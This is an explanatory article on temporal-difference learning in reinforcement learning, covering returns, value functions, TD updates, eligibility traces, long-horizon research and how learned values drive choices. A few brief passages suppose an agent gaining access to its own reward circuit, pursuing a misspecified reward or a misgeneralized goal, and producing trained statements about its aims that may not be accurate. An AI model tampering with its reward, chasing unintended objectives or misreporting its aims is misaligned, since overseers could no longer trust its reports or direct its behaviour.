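# Temporal-difference learning and how learned values motivate reinforcement-learning agents

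## What are reward, value, policy and world-model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of its central methods, trains the program to predict how much score is still to come by using each prediction to correct the one before it. These predictions are the program's learned values. In many systems they affect what the program does, either because it picks the option with the highest prediction or because the predictions are used to train the part that picks. In the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation arguably the most important thing researchers had learned about reinforcement learning in six decades.

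### The loop, the reward and the return

The learner is called the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. One example in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

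The reward is the number, not the can the robot collects. Sutton and Barto treat the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a modelling choice, and nothing in the mathematics prevents a real machine from gaining access to the circuit.

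An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at most tasks, since an action taken now can open up or close off rewards later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the episode then ends, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The return is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. Working backwards gives the same answer, since the return is 1 just before the last reward, 0.9 one step earlier, and 0.81 one step before that. Each return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and TD learning is based on this identity.

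Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends (provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded), and it favours reaching rewards sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent considers only the immediate reward. $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* points out that practitioners often train an agent to maximise the undiscounted sum while using a discount to estimate its values. Those values then predict a slightly different quantity from the one that training maximises.

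### Policy, value and the Bellman equation

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In a small problem, the policy can be a lookup table. In larger problems, it is often a neural network, and the policy may also include a long search before each move.

The value function, $V(s)$, is the return an agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows a given policy from then on. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would have picked that action, and follows the policy afterwards. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over everything that chance decides while the agent follows it:

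$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Both are facts about an environment and a policy. An agent usually has only estimates of them, and "learned value" always means the estimate.

The Bellman equation ties the values of neighbouring states together. In words, the value of a state equals the reward the agent expects on the way out of it plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. In symbols:

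$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes this as a self-consistency condition, which is a good way to think of it. Only the true values satisfy it in every state at once. An agent whose estimates violate it therefore has something to correct, even before it has seen how things turn out in the end. (For the best possible policy the equation has a variant in which the highest-valued action replaces the average over the policy's actions.)

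Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the equation with a grid of 25 squares. The agent moves north, south, east or west at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Bumping into the outer edge brings a reward of −1. Any move from a special square A brings +10 and takes the agent to the bottom of the grid, and any move from another square, B, brings +5 and takes it nearer the middle. Every other move brings 0. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Those four values average 0.75, so the equation gives the centre square 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

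The same grid shows how much immediate reward can differ from value, which predicts the rewards that follow. All four moves from the square just below A bring a reward of 0, but its value is 3.0 because a random walker there has a good chance of reaching A. On the top edge, the square between A and B has an average immediate reward of −0.25, because one move in four hits the wall, yet its value is 4.4. Square A gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because the agent is then at the bottom of the grid, where it is likely to run into the edge. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary because without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict, but they add that it is values that guide decisions.

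Values also depend on the policy, so the 8.8 for square A applies to the policy used to calculate it. If the agent instead walked straight back up to A every time, it would collect 10 on every fifth step. The value of A would then be $10/(1 - 0.9^5)$, or about 24.4, with the same rewards.

### World-models, and who does the choosing

A world-model is any knowledge the agent can use to predict the results of its actions. Sutton and Barto divide it into a part that predicts the next state and a part that predicts the reward. Not every agent has a world-model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods by what they learn from experience: model-free methods condense future rewards into a value function, a policy or both, while one-step model-based methods learn to predict the next state.

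Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between model-free and model-based choice with a hypothetical rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right at each of two forks and reaches one of four boxes. The two boxes on the left branch hold rewards of 0 and 4, and the two on the right branch hold 2 and 3. A model-free rat has run the maze many times and stored an action value for each turn. At the first fork, these values are 4 for left and 3 for right, so it goes left. It can use these cached values without knowing the maze's layout or what the boxes hold. A model-based rat stores the layout and the contents of the boxes, runs through the possible routes in advance and picks the one that ends at 4. Both rats take the same route here, so their behavior would not reveal which kind they are.

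Model-free learning can need a lot of experience, as Murphy notes, which is a serious drawback when each trial involves a real robot. Planning with a model needs less experience, but errors in the model carry over into the plans, and planning usually requires shortcuts to be feasible. Many agents combine the two methods. State values $V$ rank situations but do not specify which action leads to which situation, so an agent that has only $V$ still needs a model or a separate policy to act.

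Having a separate policy divides the agent into an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates value. The critic's estimates are used to compute the TD error, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this error as the feedback the actor uses to improve its policy. The comparison with what was expected matters more than the raw score. Suppose the rat turns left half the time at the first fork and chooses perfectly afterwards. The value of standing at that fork is 3.5. Going left is then worth 0.5 more than expected and going right 0.5 less, so training makes left turns more likely and right turns less likely, although both lead to a positive reward.

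### Motivation as what tips a choice

Motivation, in the functional sense, is whatever inside an agent makes it choose one available option over another. To test whether something motivates the agent, one can change it while holding the options and the agent's information fixed, and see whether the choice changes. One can do this as a thought experiment or, in a program, as a real one. A positive result does not show whether the agent feels anything. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are with our situation, but only as an analogy.

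By this test, the reward for an action cannot motivate the agent to choose it, because the reward arrives afterwards. The agent chooses using what it learned from earlier rewards. In the model-free rat, this is the difference between stored values of 4 and 3. In the model-based rat, it is a predicted route and a belief about what the box at the end contains. In an actor-critic agent, it is the actor's parameters. Such an agent would act the same if someone deleted the critic after training, so the critic's values motivate it only indirectly, through the habits they trained into the actor.

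Only differences between options count. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* asks what happens if every reward in a never-ending task goes up by a constant $c$. Every value then rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and every ranking stays where it was. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra 1 per step lifts all values by 10 and changes no decision. So a high learned value, taken alone, is no sign of a strong pull towards anything. (The result fails for tasks that end. In a maze where each step costs 1, adding 2 to every reward turns the cost into a wage, and the agent that never finds the exit earns the most.)

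Motivation in this sense also doesn't require learned values. Evolutionary methods, which Sutton and Barto mention in *Introduction*, run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward and vary them at random. The resulting agent reliably takes some options over others without estimating any values.

### What learned values can fail to match

We can check a learned value against the true expected return, the agent's world-model, the objective its designers intended, or the aims the agent states. A value can pass any one of these checks and fail another, so treating them as a single question about whether the agent's values are "right" causes a lot of confusion.

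A learned value is meant to estimate the true expected return, but it comes from limited experience, which can mislead. For example, suppose the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, with invented numbers and $\gamma = 0$ so that only the next reward counts. It collects 2 cans, for a reward of 2, with probability 0.8, and needs rescuing, for a reward of −3, with probability 0.2. The true action value is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. After three such searches, there is a 51 per cent chance that the robot has never run flat, in which case averaging its rewards gives an estimate of 2. More trials would bring the estimate down, but only if the robot keeps searching on a low battery.

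An agent may also know something that its values do not reflect. Suppose the reward in the maze's best box drops from 4 to 1, and the rat learns this by being placed directly in the box. A rat that plans will next go right, towards the 3. A rat that relies on cached values will still go left, because the 4 is stored for turning left at the first fork, and the rat has not made that turn since the reward changed. If an agent has both a model and a cache, the two now imply different choices, and the cache may govern its behaviour. The mismatch alone does not show which is wrong, since world-models can be wrong too.

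An agent can also fail when its values predict the return perfectly, because the return is a sum of rewards and the rewards may not capture what the designers wanted. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces. It might learn to take pieces even when this loses the game, and its values would still be correct. In their maze exercise, a robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and shows no improvement. A slow escape earns as much as a fast one, so the designers never conveyed that they wanted speed. Better value estimates would not help in either case. Even with a correct reward, an agent can do well in training and then competently pursue an unintended objective in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

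Only agents that produce language can state their aims, and the definitions of $V$ and $Q$ do not refer to such statements. When a system trained by reinforcement learning writes about what it is trying to do, that statement is an output of its policy, and training may have favoured it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The statement could still be accurate, but checking it requires evidence about what influences the system's choices, gathered independently of what the system writes about them.

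## How does the temporal-difference update work?

### From a running average to the TD update

The value of a state is an average return, so the obvious way to estimate it is to average the returns that have followed that state. An agent can do this without storing them all. If $V$ is the average of the first $n-1$ returns and the next return is $G$, the new average is

$$V \leftarrow V + \tfrac{1}{n}\,[G - V]$$

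If the average is 6 after two returns and the third return is 3, the estimate drops by a third of the gap, to 5. Many programs replace $1/n$ with a fixed fraction $\alpha$, the step size. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest return has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Old experience therefore fades, which is useful if the environment or the policy changes.

This is Monte Carlo learning. Its drawback is that the agent knows $G$ only once the episode has ended. But since $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the agent has the first term one step after leaving a state, and it already holds an estimate of $G_{t+1}$, namely the value of the state it has just reached. Putting that estimate in place of the unknown return gives the simplest TD rule, TD(0):

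$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent left, $s'$ is the state it reached, and $r$ is the reward it received on the way. The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the target. The whole bracket is the TD error, $\delta$, which is positive when the step went better than $V(s)$ predicted and negative when it went worse. The value of a finished episode is 0 by definition.

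*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives two reasons why the target is an estimate. The target uses only the next state that occurred, whereas the true value averages over all possible next states. It also uses the agent's current $V(s')$, which may be wrong. Using this estimate in place of the true value of the next state is called bootstrapping, and most of the method's strengths and weaknesses come from it.

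### Value moving back along a corridor

Suppose an agent always walks through a corridor of three rooms, from A to B to C and then out. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and 0 on every other step. All values start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

On the first walk, the steps out of A and B produce no error, because the agent predicted no reward and received none. The step out of C has an error of $1 - 0 = 1$, so $V(C)$ rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from B to C again brings no reward, but $V(C)$ is now 0.5, so the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$ and $V(B)$ rises to 0.225. The step from A to B produces no error until the third walk, when the error is $0.9 \times 0.225 = 0.2025$ and $V(A)$ rises to 0.101.

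| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 walks | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After 3 walks | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After 10 walks | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

At the limit, every temporal-difference error is zero and the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation in every room. For example, the error for the step out of A is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$.

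B gained value on the second walk from a step that gave no reward. A change in prediction is enough to cause learning, so a state several steps from any reward can gain value and then pass it on. This is slow because value moves back only one room per walk. In a corridor of 100 rooms, the first room's estimate would stay at 0 for 99 walks.

### Waiting for the outcome instead

At the end of the first walk, a Monte Carlo learner in the same corridor computes returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from A, B and C. It moves each estimate halfway to the return, to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. After three walks its estimate for A is 0.709, much closer to the true value of 0.81 than TD's 0.101. But the corridor favors Monte Carlo because nothing in it is random, so a single return equals the true value.

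*Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who keeps revising his prediction of the drive home. On leaving the office, he expects 30 minutes. Five minutes later he reaches the car, sees rain and expects 35 more. He leaves the highway at the 20-minute mark and expects 15 more, then gets stuck behind a truck and arrives after 43 minutes. If elapsed time is the "reward" and there is no discount, Monte Carlo would raise the estimate he made at the car by 3 minutes, because the rest of the drive took 38. TD would lower it by 5, because the highway took 15 minutes and he then expected 15 more. Whether the truck delay should raise the estimate made at the car depends on whether trucks are usually there, and his prediction on leaving the highway already draws on his experience of that road.

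TD also lets him learn on the way. Suppose that on another day he has spent 25 minutes in a traffic jam and expects 25 more. With TD, he can already move his initial estimate of 30 minutes towards 50, while with Monte Carlo he has to wait until he is home. In a task that never ends, the Monte Carlo update would never happen.

The two errors are closely related. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the TD errors from that point on:

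$$G_t - V(S_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

On the second walk along the corridor, the errors are 0, 0.45 and 0.5. Their discounted sum from A is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.81$, which is the full gap between A's return and its estimate of 0. TD(0) corrects A using only the first term, and the rest reaches A through B on later walks.

### Eight episodes, two answers

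With random outcomes and little data, the two methods can converge to different values. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, A and B, and no discounting. In one episode, the agent starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. Seven more episodes start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1, so both methods put $V(B)$ at 0.75. Monte Carlo puts $V(A)$ at 0, because the only return that followed A was 0. If the agent replays the eight episodes until its estimates stop changing, TD puts $V(A)$ at 0.75, because A led to B with no reward and B is worth 0.75.

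TD's value for A contradicts the only evidence about A, but it is reasonable because it matches the maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the observed episodes most probable. In that model, A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four, so A's value is exactly 0.75. TD(0), trained by replay, always converges to the values that would be correct if the maximum-likelihood model were correct. Monte Carlo converges to the values with the smallest squared error on the returns already seen. Its error on A is zero, but the agent needs predictions for episodes it has not seen yet. TD also uses less memory than storing the model explicitly, which takes memory that grows with the square of the number of states, while TD stores one number per state.

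Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, explain the same difference by looking at where trajectories cross. When two recorded trajectories pass through the same state, the agent could have arrived along either one and left along either one, which gives four possible paths. Monte Carlo averages over only the recorded trajectories, while TD averages over all the possible paths. In the example, TD combines the single step from A to B with all eight continuations from B. Averaging over more paths usually makes the estimate less noisy.

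All of this assumes that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there (the Markov property), and an agent can't determine whether that is true from one visit to A. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which gave TD learning its first formal theory, uses a game to show when TD does better than Monte Carlo and when it does worse. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. He reaches it from a position he has never seen before, and wins anyway. Monte Carlo would rate the new position as a win, while TD would rate it as nearly as bad as the position it led to, which is more sensible. But if the bad position always wins when the player reaches it through the new one, TD(0) would go on undervaluing the new position however many games he played.

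Splicing also goes wrong if the agent confuses states. In Greydanus and Olah's example, a value estimator treats two spots on opposite sides of a long barrier as neighbours, so it merges paths that the agent could never switch between. TD amplifies the resulting errors much more than Monte Carlo does.

### Sutton's random walks and Samuel's checkers

Sutton tested TD on a very simple random process. A walk starts in the middle of seven positions in a row, moves left or right with equal probability, and stops at either end. The outcome is 1 at the right end and 0 at the left, and the learner predicts the probability of finishing on the right. From left to right, the true probabilities for the five inner positions are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and compared seven settings of a parameter, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner uses the TD(0)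 rule. At $\lambda = 1$ it makes the same total corrections as the Widrow–Hoff rule, a standard supervised method that trains every prediction on the final outcome. The settings in between mix the two.

In the first experiment he replayed each training set until the predictions settled. Average error was lowest at $\lambda = 0$ and highest at $\lambda = 1$, which is the Widrow–Hoff rule. That rule provably minimises error on the training set, but it does so by fitting the chance outcomes of ten particular walks, as Monte Carlo does with state A above.

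In the second experiment, the learner saw each walk once, starting from predictions of 0.5, and Sutton tried a range of step sizes. The supervised rule was again worst at every step size, but this time the best setting was near $\lambda = 0.3$. Sutton thought TD(0) did less well because its updates spread backward slowly, as they did in the corridor. After one walk that ends on the right, TD(0) changes only the last prediction before the end.

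These results come from one toy problem that has the Markov property by construction, and the methods keep a separate estimate for each position. *Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison over 100 walks and several step sizes, and TD again does consistently better than Monte Carlo. The textbook also says that no one has proved that either method converges faster in general, and that it is unclear how best to state the question. The case for TD's speed is therefore mostly empirical, with some support from the theorem about what replay converges to.

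Sutton traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each board position towards its evaluation of the next one. Samuel called the difference delta. The program computed the later evaluation by searching several moves ahead, so that evaluation drew on more information than the earlier one.

Unlike Sutton's methods, Samuel's program had nothing tying its evaluations to the result of the game. An evaluation function that gives every position the same score has no errors between successive positions, but it is useless. Samuel included a fixed term for being ahead in pieces, which discouraged such solutions without ruling them out. During long runs of self-play the program sometimes got worse. Samuel found that setting its largest weight back to zero got it improving again, and he thought this freed it from a local optimum. Sutton suggests that the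 program may instead have drifted towards evaluations that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning. In the corridor, the reward on leaving C prevents this by providing information that bootstrapping can spread to earlier states but can't create.

### Spreading value faster

One remedy for the slow spread is to look further ahead before bootstrapping. An $n$-step return adds up the next $n$ rewards and only then uses an estimate:

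$$G_t^{(n)} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

At $n = 1$ this is the TD(0) target, and when $n$ reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. With $n = 2$ in the corridor, the first walk still gives C a value of 0.5 but also gives B a value of 0.45, and A gets its first value on the second walk instead of the third. A larger $n$ relies less on estimates, which may be wrong, and more on the rewards from one run, which may be unrepresentative, so the best $n$ depends on the task.

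TD($\lambda$) avoids choosing a single $n$ by blending them all, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. Computed directly, the blend would again make the agent wait for the outcome. Eligibility traces get round this. The agent keeps one extra number, $e(s)$, for each state. The number goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step after that. Each TD error then corrects all states at once, in proportion to their traces:

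$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta\,e(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent still leaves C with an error of 1 on its first walk along the corridor. The trace is then 1 for C, 0.45 for B and 0.2025 for A, so their values become 0.5, 0.225 and 0.101. A reaches in one walk the value that it took three walks to reach with TD(0). With $\lambda = 1$, the values after the first walk would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, the same as with Monte Carlo, but the agent would not have to store the walk.

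Greydanus and Olah report that TD($\lambda$) often works better than either extreme. This agrees with Sutton's second experiment, where $\lambda = 0.3$ worked best. Sutton also mentions a simpler method for an agent that keeps a record of the walk. The agent can update the rooms in reverse order, so that each update uses a neighbour's value that the agent has just corrected. In this example, the method again gives 0.5, 0.225 and 0.101. The agent has to wait until the walk ends, but this doesn't matter when it is learning from stored data.

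### When the estimates converge

Although TD(0) corrects estimates using other estimates, they converge with probability 1 to the true values of a fixed policy if each state has its own table entry, the agent keeps visiting every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the estimates can move as far as needed from their initial values, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. The step size $1/n$, used in a running average, satisfies both conditions.

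With a small constant step size the guarantee is weaker. The estimates are right on average in the long run, but they keep moving with the latest episodes. On the textbook's random walk, with $\alpha = 0.1$, they are about as close to the true values after 100 episodes as they ever get. (The corridor settles exactly even at $\alpha = 0.5$, because nothing in it is random.)

Sutton proved that the average TD(0) prediction converges in processes that eventually end. His proof also covers predictions that are weighted sums of features, as long as no state's features are a linear combination of other states' features. He conjectured, but did not prove, convergence for $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and their estimates can diverge.

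The theorem applies to the policy that the agent follows while it learns. If that policy changes, the values that the agent is trying to estimate change too. The theorem also gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes.

### Blocking: no surprise, no value

Because the TD error determines every change in value, a cue that accompanies reward gains no value if the agent already predicted the reward. Researchers who study animal learning call this blocking.

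Suppose an agent computes the value of a situation by adding up the weights of the cues present, and each TD error $\delta$ changes those weights by $\alpha\delta$. A tone repeatedly sounds just before a reward of 1, until the tone's weight reaches 1. Then a light comes on together with the tone, and the same reward follows. The prediction is $1 + 0$ and the reward is 1, so the error is zero and the light's weight stays at 0, even after hundreds of pairings. If the tone and light had appeared together from the start, each would have ended up with a weight of 0.5.

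Changing the surprise changes the result. If the reward rises to 2 when the light first appears, the error is 1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ both weights go up by 0.5. If instead the reward stays at 1 and the light comes on one step before the tone, the light does gain value, because the move from light to tone is a move from a prediction of 0 to a prediction of 1. An earlier warning improves the prediction in a way that a simultaneous one does not. (The same error signal resembles the activity of some dopamine neurons.)

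Blocking depends on the cues sharing one prediction. A learner with a separate table entry for each situation would treat "tone and light" as a new state and learn its value from scratch. When cues share a prediction, a cue's learned weight measures what it added to the prediction at the time of learning. An agent could therefore have a world-model that correctly links the light to the reward and still assign no value to the light on its own.

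### Long horizons

In the corridor, a greater distance from the reward only slows learning. When a neural network does the estimating, distance can also make the estimates less accurate, because each target contains some error that passes to the estimate one step earlier. If every target in an undiscounted task of 1,000 steps is too high by 0.01, the estimate at the start is too high by 10. With 64-step returns, the error passes through only about 16 estimates, so the same bias per target adds up to 0.16. This is a bad case, since real errors partly cancel.

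Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, looked for this build-up in a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. They trained networks to estimate action values using either one-step or 64-step targets, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets.

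Both versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values and got worse with distance from the goal. Small TD errors are therefore weak evidence that the values are right, because each estimate can nearly agree with its neighbour while the estimates along the chain drift far from the true values. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The paper acknowledges that some untried setting might work, but says the computing required would itself count as poor scaling.

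They also tested four standard methods on four hard simulated robotics tasks, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings how to reach any given goal. The recordings contained a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving a set of cubes. Replacing one-step targets with $n$-step returns in one of the methods, without changing the network, substantially improved results on many of the tasks.

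This only partly supports their diagnosis, because one of the four methods imitates the recordings and another learns values without TD, so TD can't explain every failure. Splitting the policy into a part that picks subgoals and a part that reaches them also helped, though on a different set of tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that long horizons make both values and policies harder to learn. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons and was the only one to achieve non-trivial results on all four tasks, but no method they tried mastered all four, even with a billion steps.

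Longer returns only divide the problem by $n$. For goal-reaching tasks, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, propose a rule that grows much more slowly with distance. If the agent earns 1 on arrival and nothing before, and actions have predictable results, the best value of goal $g$ from state $s$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps between them. Values along a route then multiply, and the agent can estimate a long trip from two shorter ones through a midpoint $w$:

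$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

With ideal midpoints, each application can double the distance covered, so a trip of 1,024 steps needs about 10 levels of estimates built on estimates, while one-step TD needs about 1,024. Taking the maximum over every midpoint would select those whose values the network overestimates, so *Transitive RL* considers only midpoints on the same recorded trajectory and uses a softened maximum. *Transitive RL* reports better results than earlier methods of this kind on tasks of more than 1,000 steps.

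Two papers from September 2026 address weaknesses in this rule. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains the values of short segments before those of the longer segments built from them, much as Sutton's reverse sweep does in the corridor, and reports more precise long-range values than *Transitive RL*. On its own, this training order recovers only the values of the recorded behaviour, so a second training objective has to join routes from different recordings.

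*GTRL* (2026) identifies a more basic fault. When actions have uncertain results, the multiplying rule converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data, so a risky step that succeeded once by chance looks reliable. The rule also never trains pairs of states and goals that no single recording connects. The paper proposes fixing both faults with the one-step TD target, which averages over the states that can follow an action and needs no midpoint. When both targets are available, the algorithm uses the larger one, so the multiplying rule handles long distances and TD handles single steps.

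## How do learned values turn into actions?

A value estimate affects behaviour only if some part of the agent uses it. An agent can compare stored values each time it chooses an action. It can use values during training to shape a separate policy, which then acts without them. Or it can simulate several courses of action and use values to score the state where each one ends. If someone altered the values after training, an agent that compares them or plans with them could change its behaviour at once, while an agent with a separate policy would behave as before.

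### Comparing values at the moment of choice

The simplest design keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and chooses greedily, meaning it takes the action with the highest estimate. A purely greedy agent can get stuck, because it may never retry an action that went badly the first time. With a small probability ε, an ε-greedy agent picks at random from all its actions, and it chooses greedily the rest of the time.

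Softmax choice instead gives every action a probability that depends on its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature, $\tau$, sets how strongly the agent favours higher values. Suppose the model-free rat is at the first fork of the maze, with stored values of 4 for left and 3 for right, and can also turn back, which is worth 0.

| Choice rule | Left (4) | Right (3) | Back (0) |
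|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Softmax, τ = 5 | 44.1% | 36.1% | 19.8% |

When the ε-greedy rat does not take its best option, it is as likely to turn back as to go right. In the same situation, the softmax rat at a low temperature usually picks whichever of those two actions has the higher learned value.

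Greedy choice depends only on the order of the values, while softmax choice also depends on the gaps between them. If the estimate for right rose from 3 to 3.5, the greedy rat would still always go left, but the softmax rat at $\tau = 1$ would go right 37 per cent of the time instead of 27. Multiplying all the values by 10 would have the same effect on a softmax agent as dividing its temperature by 10. So one can't tell from the values alone how reliably an agent will take its highest-valued option.

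### Sarsa and Q-learning

An agent can learn action values by applying the TD update to pairs of states and actions. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in $s'$ and picks its next action, $a'$. The Sarsa rule, which takes its name from the sequence $s, a, r, s', a'$, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest value available in the next state, whichever action the agent goes on to take:

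$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning it estimates the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random exploration. Q-learning is off-policy, so it estimates the values of the best possible policy while the agent follows a different one. The agent's behaviour still affects Q-learning, because it determines which state-action pairs get updated.

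With a table of values and suitable step sizes, Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair. For Sarsa to reach the same values, the agent must also reduce its exploration toward zero, for example by setting ε to $1/t$ at step $t$.

A variant called Expected Sarsa replaces $Q(s',a')$ with the average of the next action values, weighted by how likely a policy is to choose each action. If that policy is the agent's own, the target equals Sarsa's on average but is less noisy. If the policy is greedy, the target is exactly Q-learning's. Sarsa and Q-learning therefore differ in the policy they assume from the next step onwards.

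These agents consult their values at every step, so an update can change their behaviour in the middle of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid where a crosswind pushes the agent off course and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. A Monte Carlo learner could adopt a policy that keeps it in one place forever, because it would learn only when the episode ended. Sarsa lowers the values of the useless actions during the episode, until another action has a higher value. With ε = 0.1, it had learned the shortest route of 15 steps well before step 8,000, although continued exploration kept the average episode at about 17 steps.

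### Using values to train an actor

In an actor-critic agent, the actor doesn't look up values when it chooses. A simple actor stores a preference $h(s,b)$ for each action $b$ and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula. After the agent takes action $a$, the critic computes its TD error $\delta$, and the actor changes its preferences in that state:

$$h(s,b) \leftarrow h(s,b) + \beta\,\delta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b = a] - \pi(b \mid s)\big)$$

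The term $\mathbb{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is the actor's step size. A positive error makes the action more likely next time, and a negative error makes it less likely.

Suppose the rat has equal preferences for left and right, and its critic correctly values the fork at 3.5. A left turn then gives an error of 0.5 and a right turn −0.5. With $\beta = 1$, a left turn raises the preference for left by 0.25 and lowers that for right by the same amount, so the probability of going left rises from 50 to 62 per cent. A right turn changes the preferences in the same way.

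The rat has not yet found any food when this happens. *Reinforcement Learning* compares the critic's role to conditioned reinforcement in animals, in which something that predicts a reward itself comes to reinforce behaviour, as money does for people.

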